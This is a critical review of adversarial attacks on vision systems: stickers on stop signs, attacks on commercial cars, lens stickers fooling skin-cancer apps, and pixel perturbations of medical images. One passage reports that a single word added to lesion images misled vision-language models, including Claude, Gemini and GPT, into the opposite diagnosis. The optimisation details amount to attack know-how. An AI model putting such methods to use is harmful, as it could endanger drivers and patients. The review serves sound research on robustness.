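This evidence was weaker than it looked, because at 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the clean signs, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. Nor did distance always weaken the attack. With a coarser pattern made for a sign classifier, the detection rate was 70% of the clean rate at half a metre and only 23% of it at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues had not averaged over viewing conditions when they computed their perturbations, so it isn't surprising that the effect depended on the camera's position.

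The RP2 signs were a better test, because their makers had averaged over distances and angles when designing them. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between classifiers, which had been fooled, and detectors, which had not, to cropping. A sign cropped neatly and resized to 32 by 32 pixels looks much the same from 10 feet as from 40, so the classifier doesn't have to handle most of the variation in scale. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had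 yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Their argument about cropping is sound, but the test also changed the model. The RP2 team had computed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so showing them to YOLO tested whether the attack transferred to another model as well as how detectors differ from classifiers. The test could not show whether stickers computed for YOLO would work. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) replied in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the same RP2 paper under another title, that attacks on detectors were outside its scope.

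*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) reported attacks that fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, although the attacks needed large perturbations.

The RP2 team responded with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so an attacker hiding a stop sign has to prevent a detection in any of 1,805 boxes. The researchers changed the loss to the highest stop-sign probability in any box and reduced it until it fell below the detection threshold. While optimizing the pattern, they also moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene, because their early patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved.

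The researchers filmed each sign starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The researchers made the patterns for YOLO v2, so the figures for Faster R-CNN measure how well the attack transfers to a model they had not used.

| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
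| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Unlike the original RP2 formula, this one counts every frame, even if the detector would have missed a clean sign in it. The 30-foot distance is also short, since a car at 25 mph covers it in less than a second and would have to start braking earlier. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles and complete control systems as open questions.

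Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with white-box access and included tests from a moving car. They printed whole stop signs, altering only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. Indoors, the detector mistook one sign for a person, as intended, in 13 of 15 photographs (87%) and recognized it as a stop sign in only one. Fainter patterns were much less effective, with a targeted success rate of 13% for "person".

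In the drive-by tests, each altered sign stood next to a real one in a parking lot, and the car approached from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In the 405 frames of the "person" video, it recognized the altered sign once, classified it as a person 190 times and detected nothing there 214 times. It never recognized the "sports ball" sign in 445 frames, or an untargeted version in 367. These results are stronger evidence than the YOLO tests because the detection of the real sign rules out poor light or distance as the cause of the failures.

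The patterns transferred badly to other detectors, though. Chen and colleagues list results for seven, and six of them still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted version. The "person" sign transferred better, with three of the seven finding a stop sign in four photographs or fewer. Lu and colleagues had been right about the stickers of 2017, but within months it was clear that an attacker who knows a particular detector can design a sign to fool it.

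### Spectacle frames and the toaster sticker

In experiments by Sharif and colleagues, three of the researchers wore eyeglass frames that cost about 22 cents each to print. They tested the frames on two face-recognition networks, one trained on ten people and the other on 143. The conditions were easier than on a road, with the wearers in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression.

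Avoiding recognition was fairly easy. In five of six tests, the network failed to recognize the wearer in 97% to 100% of photographs. In the other test, the standard frames failed completely, perhaps because the wearer was the only person in the training set who wore glasses. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80%.

Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. Four of six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When Sharif and colleagues required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, as a real door lock would, the success rates of two attempts fell from 88% to 48% and 75%, and those of the two weakest fell to zero.

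An attacker has to design spectacle frames for a particular face, and RP2 stickers for a particular sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a round sticker that works in any scene. They optimized its average effect over many photographs, placing it at a random position, size and angle in each. The VGG16 network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the network classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

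Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent. The patch gives the network a stronger signal for "toaster" than a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective when pasted into the scene. If they are right, a detector should be harder to fool this way, because it can label the patch as a toaster and still find the banana.

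They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may partly explain the limited effect.

### Tests on commercial cars

By 2019 researchers were attacking commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed limit signs that consistently fooled one car's sign recognition, though the researchers had no access to its model. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that another team used false lane markings to steer Tesla's Autopilot into the oncoming lane, and that a third tested a translucent patch on a Tesla Model X. Success on one car shows that an attack is possible, but gives little indication of how many other cars it would work on.

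Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they did not name. They chose three published attacks that aim to hide a sign and had transferred between detection models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, one from 2019 and one from 2022. They computed the stickers on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and a version of Faster R-CNN, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They then drove each car past the signs on the roof of a parking structure and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should.

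Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, making five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three attacks and two surrogates, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never succeeded, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their patterns transferred between academic models.

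Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used the 2019 attack with YOLO v5. Neither attack worked on that car's speed limit recognition. The 2022 attack, whose inventors had used it to fool an unidentified commercial car, failed on all four.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every sale of five brands, as though all of a brand's models had the same software. The researchers tested only four models, each from a different brand.

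### From a missed frame to a missed sign

One reason that attacks with high published success rates did so badly on real cars is that the attackers did not know the model. The 2018 stickers had already shown how much results can vary between models. Outdoors, they hid the sign from YOLO in 63.5% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 18.9%. Transfer rates also depend heavily on which models researchers test. The 2022 attack had a reported transfer rate of 89.8%, but it averaged 35.7% when Wang and colleagues tried it on six other academic detectors.

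Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars behaved as though a sign were still there after it had been hidden. They showed a parked car the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car can store a sign after detecting it for a single second.

Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and let fⱼ be the probability that the attack works in stretch j. The system-level success rates are then

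hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

If an attack hides a sign 90% of the time in each of five stretches, it hides the sign in all five only 59% of the time. An attack that produces a false sign 30% of the time in each stretch produces at least one 83% of the time.

The researchers applied this to printed stop signs outdoors, using white-box attacks. RP2 hid the sign from its target detector in all frames from 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% after allowing for memory. The correction can also reverse a ranking. Frame by frame, the hiding version of the 2019 attack looked about three times as effective as the version that makes a false sign appear, but with memory included, the rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for false signs. The commercial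 tests covered only hiding attacks, so they may have left out the more dangerous kind.

Memory can't explain all of the attacks' failures. All six attacks failed on the one car that did not store signs in memory, and the only car fooled by an attack did store them. Poor transfer must therefore account for much of the result.

The slow speed probably made hiding the sign harder, too. The cars started about 50 metres away and drove at 5 mph, so each approach took about 22 seconds, compared with just over three at 35 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any one second, and the car needs one second to memorize it, then by the formula, which treats each second as independent, the attack would succeed in about 10% of the slow approaches and 73% of the fast ones. The 6.67% could therefore be too low for ordinary traffic.

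A self-driving car may not run a stop sign even when its software misses the sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that signs blow over in the wind and some junctions that should have one don't, so the car has to cope safely with a missing stop sign anyway. The paper adds that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down than alter it to fool the software. But a bag also hides the sign from human drivers, so somebody will probably report it, whereas a sign with stickers that people can still read may stay up for months.

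### Vision-language models and robots

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model that describes the camera image in words and chooses what the car should do, so a patch could affect both the description and the driving decision. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that earlier physical attacks were mostly designed for separate vision modules and are hard to transfer to these systems, while attacks on the new models had been mostly digital. Its camouflage pattern is meant to work physically and is computed over varying scales and viewpoints, much as the road-sign attacks were. The researchers report that it produced wrong driving commands across several models and outperformed earlier attacks by 30% on their own measures.

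Transferability is again an obstacle for an attacker who does not know which model a car uses. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites surveys that count more than 20 designs, with different sensors, image encoders and language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one design also works on another.

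Researchers have begun to attack robots in the same way. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites many attacks on driving models and one on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. *TRAP* is another attack on vision-language-action models.

The researchers compared the driving models in CARLA, a simulator, where a wrong decision hurts nobody and a patch's effect can be traced from the image through the description to the steering. But CARLA renders the patch as well as the street, so the experiment can't show whether a printed patch would still work when filmed by a real camera.

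## Marks on the skin and stickers on the lens

Researchers have also tested physical attacks on classifiers for skin photographs by putting marks on the skin next to the mole and on the camera lens.

Most of the classifiers in these experiments decide whether a lesion is a melanoma or a benign mole (a nevus). A classifier's sensitivity is the share of melanomas that it flags, and its specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Hiding melanomas lowers sensitivity and causing false alarms lowers specificity, and a mark that does one may be useless for the other.

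### Ink beside a mole

In *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy*, Kügler and colleagues (2019) drew dots and lines on the skin near the moles of eight participants. They took 51 clean images and 111 altered ones, and ran them through 25 networks (five architectures, each trained five times). On average, accuracy was 30.8% lower on the altered images than on the clean ones, and half the diagnoses changed. Not every change was a new error, since a network that misclassified the clean image could switch to the right answer.

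Training each architecture five times was a sensible precaution, because networks with the same design end up with different weights if their training starts from different random values, and a single network might be unusually sensitive to ink. But all the images came from eight people, so the peculiarities of one person's skin could have affected a good part of the result, however many networks were trained.

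Kügler and colleagues' marks were not optimised, unlike the RP2 road-sign stickers, so an attacker could make similar ones with a pen and no knowledge of the model. But similar marks also get onto skin by accident, so the experiment measures how badly the networks handle artefacts at least as much as it measures an attack. It also sets no upper limit on the effect of an optimised mark. Because the moles were not suspicious, the results cannot show that ink would cause a melanoma to be classified as benign.

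A study from the same year did include melanomas. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, with more than 120,000 dermatoscope images in its training data. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, marked the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and photographed them again. They then cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

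| Images | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms, and the share of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% to 28%. Yet the classifier still ranked the lesions fairly well. A randomly chosen melanoma had a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign mole without ink, and a 92% chance with it. Ink mostly raised the benign moles' scores past a fixed threshold without raising them above the melanomas' scores.

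The researchers suspect that the network learned from its training data to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Surgeons mark lesions that they intend to remove, so ink may have appeared more often in pictures of melanomas. If so, drawing on the skin could make this classifier raise a false alarm but is unlikely to hide a cancer from it. It missed only one melanoma without ink, and it flagged that one with ink. A model trained on different data could respond differently.

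With cropping, there were also fewer false alarms than with the unmarked photographs, 3 instead of 17. So the skin around the mole, or the size of the mole in the frame, seems to have caused false alarms even when there was no ink.

### How much the answer changes without an attack

To judge whether a mark changed a diagnosis, one needs to know how often the diagnosis changes between two ordinary photographs of the same mole. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built melanoma classifiers that did about as well as dermatologists on standard test images. They then tested the classifiers on repeat photographs from a veterans' hospital, taken for dermatologists to assess remotely. For 24 of 79 lesions (30%), the diagnosis changed depending on the photograph used.

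Some of that variation came from the way clinics take such pictures, with several angles and magnifications for each lesion. But the answer also changed for 16 of 101 lesions from the same hospital when Young and colleagues simply rotated or flipped images by computer, or adjusted their brightness and contrast. Across all their test sets, such changes produced a wrong answer for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

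A commercial product with better equipment gave more consistent predictions. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, took 2,744 images of 385 lesions with a video dermatoscope under standard conditions. They varied the zoom, turned the instrument in steps of 90 degrees, and sometimes retook the picture without changing either. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of the repeat images. This figure counts images, whereas the 30% counts lesions with at least one disagreement, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks.

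These baselines suggest that some diagnoses in the experiment by Kügler and colleagues would have changed without any marks. The result for surgical ink is more convincing, because random variation should shift diagnoses in both directions, but the ink shifted them overwhelmingly towards melanoma.

Du-Harpur and colleagues treat ordinary variation in images as a form of attack. According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), they built a classifier for melanomas and benign moles and described two new kinds of adversarial attack on it, one that changes the image's colour balance and one that rotates the image. The same weaknesses appeared when they retrained the model on different data. Accuracy also depended on whether the picture came from an iPhone, a Samsung device or a digital camera, which the researchers attribute partly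 to colour balance.

A rotation is an attack when somebody chooses it for its effect. Suppose each new photograph has a 7.5% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. A person who takes ten photographs then has a 54% chance (1 − 0.925¹⁰) of getting at least one changed answer, and can submit the photograph that produced it. The true figure is probably lower, because borderline lesions change often and clear ones hardly ever. Still, an attacker who can retake the picture and see the answer each time needs no ink or gradients, and the only trace is a slightly tilted photograph.

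*Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) also found that changes people barely notice can affect skin classifiers. The study's countermeasures reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### One pattern for every photograph

*Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) puts the pattern on the camera lens, so it affects every picture the camera takes, whereas a pen mark affects only the pictures of one lesion. The sticker is a transparent film with a few small dots. A dot on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears in the photograph as a soft, translucent smudge.

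They model the effect of one dot by mixing its colour into each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × γ

Here γ is the colour of the dot and α is its opacity at that pixel. The opacity fades outwards from the centre according to α = αₘₐₓ · exp(−dᵝ), where d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius. The constant β determines how abruptly the edge fades.

Suppose αₘₐₓ is 0.3 and β is 1, and a dot with a brightness of 50 lies over an area with a brightness of 200. At the centre of the dot, the new brightness is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. One radius away, α is 0.11 and the brightness is 183. At two radii, the brightness is almost unchanged at 199. If there are several dots, the program applies the formula once for each.

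This gives the attacker far less freedom than a digital attack does, and printing finer dots does not help. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes the smudge fainter but no smaller.

To measure the effect of a printed dot, the researchers first fixed the camera in place and photographed the same scene with and without the dot. They then adjusted their formula for its effect until it reproduced the difference. Repeating this for 50 dots gave them a single realistic radius, opacity and fade, so only the position and colour of each dot could still vary. With ten colours and a 45 by 45 grid of positions, each dot had 20,250 options.

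The program tries every option for one dot while the others stay where they are, keeps the best, and moves on to the next dot. It repeats this until nothing improves, then uses gradients to adjust the positions slightly. The best option is the one that maximizes

the sum over training images x of [ J(π(x), y) − J(π(x), t) ],

where π(x) is the image with the dots added, y is the correct class, t is the target class and J is the loss. The sum runs over many photographs of one kind of object, such as keyboards, so the dots have to work on keyboards in general. In the RP2 calculation, the stickers moved with the sign. Here the dots stay at the same place in the frame and the object moves behind them.

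For the physical test, the researchers printed stickers with six dots on an office laser printer. They had white-box access to the classifier, ResNet-50, which sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. Each video has 1,000 frames and shows an object from various angles and distances.

| Object | Target class | Frames classified correctly | Frames classified as target | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
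| Keyboard | Computer mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Stop sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

On average, the sticker produced the target class in 52.5% of frames, and the network classified the object correctly in 26.7%. These are good results for six dots, but successive frames of one object look much alike, so 1,000 frames amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. When the researchers added the dots digitally to a varied set of test photographs, the success rate was 36% for getting keyboards classified as mice and 34% for getting street signs classified as guitar picks. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how well a sticker would work on objects in general. The 49.6% in the abstract of *Adversarial camera stickers* matches the result of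 another digital test, which used ten dots, and not the video results.

The experiment is still convincing because of its choice of target. A dirty lens can easily cause mistakes, but there is no reason for it to turn keyboards into mice in particular. The network classified 0% of the clean test photographs of keyboards as "mouse". This check is not possible with an app that can only output "melanoma" or "benign", because every mistake on a melanoma is the one the attacker wanted.

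### Stickers on three skin-cancer apps

Oda and Takemoto (2025) applied this idea to medicine in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, published in *Scientific Reports*. They could not inspect the models inside the apps, so they trained surrogate models, computed dot patterns on those, and relied on transferability. Flinn (2025) reports in *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds* that the training data was a public set of 10,000 skin lesion images. The researchers then put the printed stickers on the cameras of mobile devices running three skin cancer apps and photographed pictures of lesions on a monitor.

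The table shows the results for the pattern computed on ResNet-18, a small standard network. It includes only melanomas that the app classified correctly without a sticker. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval, calculated from the counts.

| App | Melanomas misclassified with the sticker | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 of 67 | 76.1% | 65–85% |
| Second | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53–98% |
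| Third | 9 of 17 | 52.9% | 31–74% |

Benign moles mostly kept their correct classification. Flinn describes the study as the first to show that a physical attack can manipulate commercial skin-cancer apps.

The success rates are far higher than the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured when they tried stickers designed for academic detectors on commercial cars. Several differences could explain the gap. The stickers had to make a car miss a sign during its whole approach, whereas an app classifies a single photograph. The app also has only two possible answers, so any change that crosses the boundary between them is enough. Medical models tend to start from the same few pretrained networks, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out, which should help a pattern transfer from a surrogate model to the app. But part of the gap may come from how the app experiment was set up.

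Its biggest weakness is that Oda and Takemoto report only a camera with no sticker as the baseline for the physical test, although they tested random dot patterns digitally. The film may scatter light and soften the picture, and any smudge hides some detail, wherever it sits. The physical test therefore shows that the stickers changed the apps' answers, but not how much of the effect came from the design of the pattern. If a blank film or randomly placed dots would have done nearly as well, the test mainly shows that the apps are sensitive to dirty lenses, which are a much more common problem than attacks.

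The stickers affected the apps' readings of melanomas but not of benign moles, which fits two explanations. The pattern may have worked as designed, making melanomas look benign, or the stickers may just have blurred the image. Dermatologists recognize melanomas partly by irregular borders and uneven colour. If the apps rely on similar features, blurring them could also push melanomas towards "benign" without affecting moles that lack them. Photographing the same lesions through a blank film and through random dots of the same size and colour would separate the two explanations and would not cost much.

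The scoring also favoured the attack. For two of the three apps, the researchers allowed up to three trials and counted the attack as successful if any of them gave a wrong answer. If each trial has a chance q of a wrong answer and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one in three is 1 − (1 − q)³. A q of 22% is then enough for a success rate of 52.9%, 38% for 76.1%, and 50% for 87.5%. The lower figure in each pair is the risk for a patient who takes only one photograph.

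The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many successes would occur without any sticker. At the 7.5% rate of change Zimmermann and colleagues measured, three repeat photographs would produce at least one changed answer for at most 21% of lesions. All three intervals in the table lie above that. But answers from a phone pointed at a monitor are presumably less consistent than those from a clinical video dermatoscope, and the 30% of lesions with inconsistent answers in the veterans' hospital photographs is close to the lower end of the third app's interval. Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the result on 67 melanomas, but it is harder to rule out a large contribution for the app tested on 17.

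The denominators are small partly because the apps are inaccurate. Oda and Takemoto could attack only the melanomas that an app had recognized without a sticker, which left 8 for one app and 17 for another. An app that misses many melanomas on clean pictures is already dangerous to rely on, and a sticker adds fewer missed melanomas than the success rate suggests. Suppose an app recognizes 40 of 100 melanomas and a sticker hides 30 of those 40. The attack success rate is 75%, but the number of missed melanomas rises from 60 to 90.

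Some of that weakness may come from the monitor. The apps' makers presumably designed them for photographs of skin, and a screen adds its own colours, glow and pixel grid. Showing the lesions on a screen let the researchers test known melanomas without recruiting patients and repeat a test on the same picture. But both the clean accuracy and the sticker's effect could be different on real skin.

Flinn adds that the attack requires no technical skill. That is true of putting the sticker on the phone, but somebody must first train a surrogate model, measure how the printer and camera render the dots, and compute the pattern. Others can then copy the sticker, which works on every photograph until somebody removes it. It is easy to overlook because many people already have a transparent protective film over their phone's camera.

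### A word in the picture

Some people now upload pictures of their skin to a general-purpose vision-language model instead of a specialized app. These models also process any text in the picture, so a written word can influence them in a way it would not influence an ordinary classifier.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested this on 26 benign moles and 26 melanomas with the consumer versions of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They added one small word to a corner of each image, "malign" for the benign moles and "benign" for the melanomas, and submitted every image three times. Without the word, the models were right in 58% to 62% of answers, not much better than chance, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. With the word, Claude and Gemini each got none of 156 answers right, and GPT got three.

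This was a digital attack. The researchers added the word to the image file and did not test a version written on skin. A physical version is easy to imagine because doctors already write on skin and place labelled rulers beside lesions. A handwritten word might work as well as a typed one if the model could read it at an angle and in poor light. Any doctor who looked at the photograph would notice the word but would have no reason to follow it.

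Unlike the sticker experiment, this one includes a check on whether general damage to the image explains the errors. The word shifted the models' answers towards the diagnosis it named, "malignant" for benign moles and "benign" for melanomas. Their answers to other questions, such as the patient's sex and the location of the lesion, hardly changed. Although accuracy fell, all three models' stated confidence was slightly higher with the word than without it, averaged over this test and two variants that put the word in the file's metadata.

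Güler and colleagues call this a worst case, since the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to write the opposite. An attacker who only wanted a particular answer, such as "benign", would not need to know it. Gemini already called most melanomas "benign" without the added word, so the word had few correct answers to overturn. It had classified every benign mole correctly by majority vote of three answers, and writing the opposite diagnosis reversed all of those results.

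### Endoscopes, eyes, slides and X-rays

Outside dermatology, there is very little physical evidence. No published experiment appears to have put a designed pattern in front of an endoscope or a retinal camera, or on a pathology slide, and recorded the image again with the real instrument. Researchers have instead attacked models in these fields by changing stored files.

Papers in the field sometimes make this gap easy to miss. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against adversarial patches, cites earlier work as saying that patches in medical images can be physically realizable and can resemble occlusions or scanner defects. That may well be right, but a digital patch that looks like a scanner defect has not been through a scanner, and the printed face perturbations of Sharif and colleagues show how much a pattern can change between the file and the captured image.

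Radiography may be a partial exception. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists a 2022 conference paper on how "physical adversarial attacks" affect models that classify Covid cases. An X-ray machine has no lens to put a sticker on, and the radiographer might notice a dense object taped to the patient.

The other instruments differ in how well they would suit a lens sticker. A retinal camera is probably the closest match to a phone, since it takes a standard view of every patient through the same lens, and a pattern on that lens would affect all of them. An endoscope moves constantly, and staff clean and disinfect it between patients, so a sticker on its tip probably wouldn't last. An attacker could put ink on a pathology slide, but the scanner focuses on the tissue at high magnification, so a dot on top of the cover glass would be out of focus,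 like a dot on a lens. Somebody with access to the instrument could test each of these guesses in an afternoon, using a printer and a few test images.

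## Digital changes that mislead the model but not the doctor

Someone who can alter the stored image can set every pixel exactly, so they can mislead the model with a much fainter pattern than ink or stickers would require. A doctor who opens the file will usually see no difference.

### Computing the change

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). This works well only if the gradient keeps its direction over the whole step. Suppose changing one pixel by d levels raises the loss by 2d − d². The slope at d = 0 is positive, so with ε = 2 the method raises the pixel by two levels. The loss then increases by 4 − 4 = 0, because the step has passed over the peak at d = 1.

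Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

With steps of half a level, the pixel in the example moves to 0.5 and then to 1, where the slope is zero and the loss has risen by 1. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. If ε is 2, a pixel that began at 100 stays between 98 and 102 no matter how many steps the program takes. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, whereas the basic iterative attack starts from the original image.

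How much ε lets a pixel change depends on the scale of the pixel values. An ε of 0.02 allows a change of about 5 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, but only about 2.5 if they run from −1 to 1. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) used the −1 to 1 scale and found that a perturbation of 0.02 was almost imperceptible in retinal photographs and tissue slides, and subtle but visible on chest X-rays. They judged this by comparing the original and altered images side by side, which a radiologist who has only the altered image cannot do.

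Experiments of this kind usually add the perturbation to the small image that the network receives, often 200 to 500 pixels wide, rather than to the full-size file in the archive. An attacker who could alter only the archived file would have to account for the resizing when computing the perturbation.

### Classifiers for the retina, chest and skin

Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers that they had modelled on well-known published systems. One detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough to refer to a specialist, one detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in dermatoscope images. All three started from a pretrained ResNet-50.

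The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, targeting the wrong answer for each image. For the black-box attacks, they computed the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same design. They also made adversarial patches with the method used for the toaster sticker. As a control, they pasted in ordinary patches from the images that the classifier assigned most confidently to the target class. The table gives accuracy over all test images, including those the classifier got wrong without an attack.

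| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The black-box PGD attack succeeded on about 84% of the chest X-rays and 57% of the skin images that the classifiers had originally classified correctly, assuming that the images they had originally misclassified stayed misclassified. Under the white-box attack, the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on clean images.

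The ordinary patch lowered the chest classifier's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.94 to 0.54. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. It is a better measure here than accuracy, which barely moved, presumably because most of the test images showed no collapsed lung. A classifier could miss many of the collapsed lungs and still be right most of the time.

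White-box PGD lowered the AUC to 0.000 in all three fields, which means every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one. To do this, the researchers had to know the correct answer for each image and push its score toward the wrong one. Real attackers may have a simpler aim. The fraudulent doctor Finlayson and colleagues imagined, for example, would want the same profitable diagnosis every time.

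The patch transferred to the unseen skin classifier far better than the PGD perturbation did, and it does not have to be recalculated for each patient. But a doctor would easily notice the coloured disc on the X-ray and question it, and would still diagnose the patient correctly.

### Whether medical models are easier to fool

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) repeated these white-box attacks with smaller perturbations. With ε at 1/255, PGD lowered accuracy from 91% to 0% on retinal photographs, from 94% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 88% to 0.4% on skin images. The one-step attack lowered accuracy to between 1% and 2% on the retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and to 30% on the skin images.

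Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than ordinary photographs, which often need an ε above 8/255. The comparison is unfair because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular class out of a thousand, while Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded with any wrong answer. In an early example by Goodfellow and colleagues, GoogLeNet also misclassified a photograph after a change of about one brightness level (1/255).

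Another of their results makes the claim harder to assess. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes and attacked each with ε at 0.3/255. After the one-step attack, the classifiers kept 17%, 11% and 4% of their original accuracy, so the attack became easier as the number of classes grew. By that reasoning, an untargeted attack on a thousand-class photograph classifier should be easier still.

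An 8-bit file cannot store a change of 0.3 of a level, because rounding restores the original value. A perturbation this small works only if the attacker can pass unrounded values directly to the network, or if the file records finer steps, as many CT and X-ray files do.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the vulnerability. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture. In maps of the network's sensitivity to each pixel, the most sensitive areas were larger in some medical images than in photographs. They give more weight to the second, that the networks are too complex for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to separate a thousand kinds of object, and here it separates two. To support this, they changed images step by step in two directions, one taken from the classifier's own gradient and the other from surrogate models, and plotted the loss. The loss rose steeply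 around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs.

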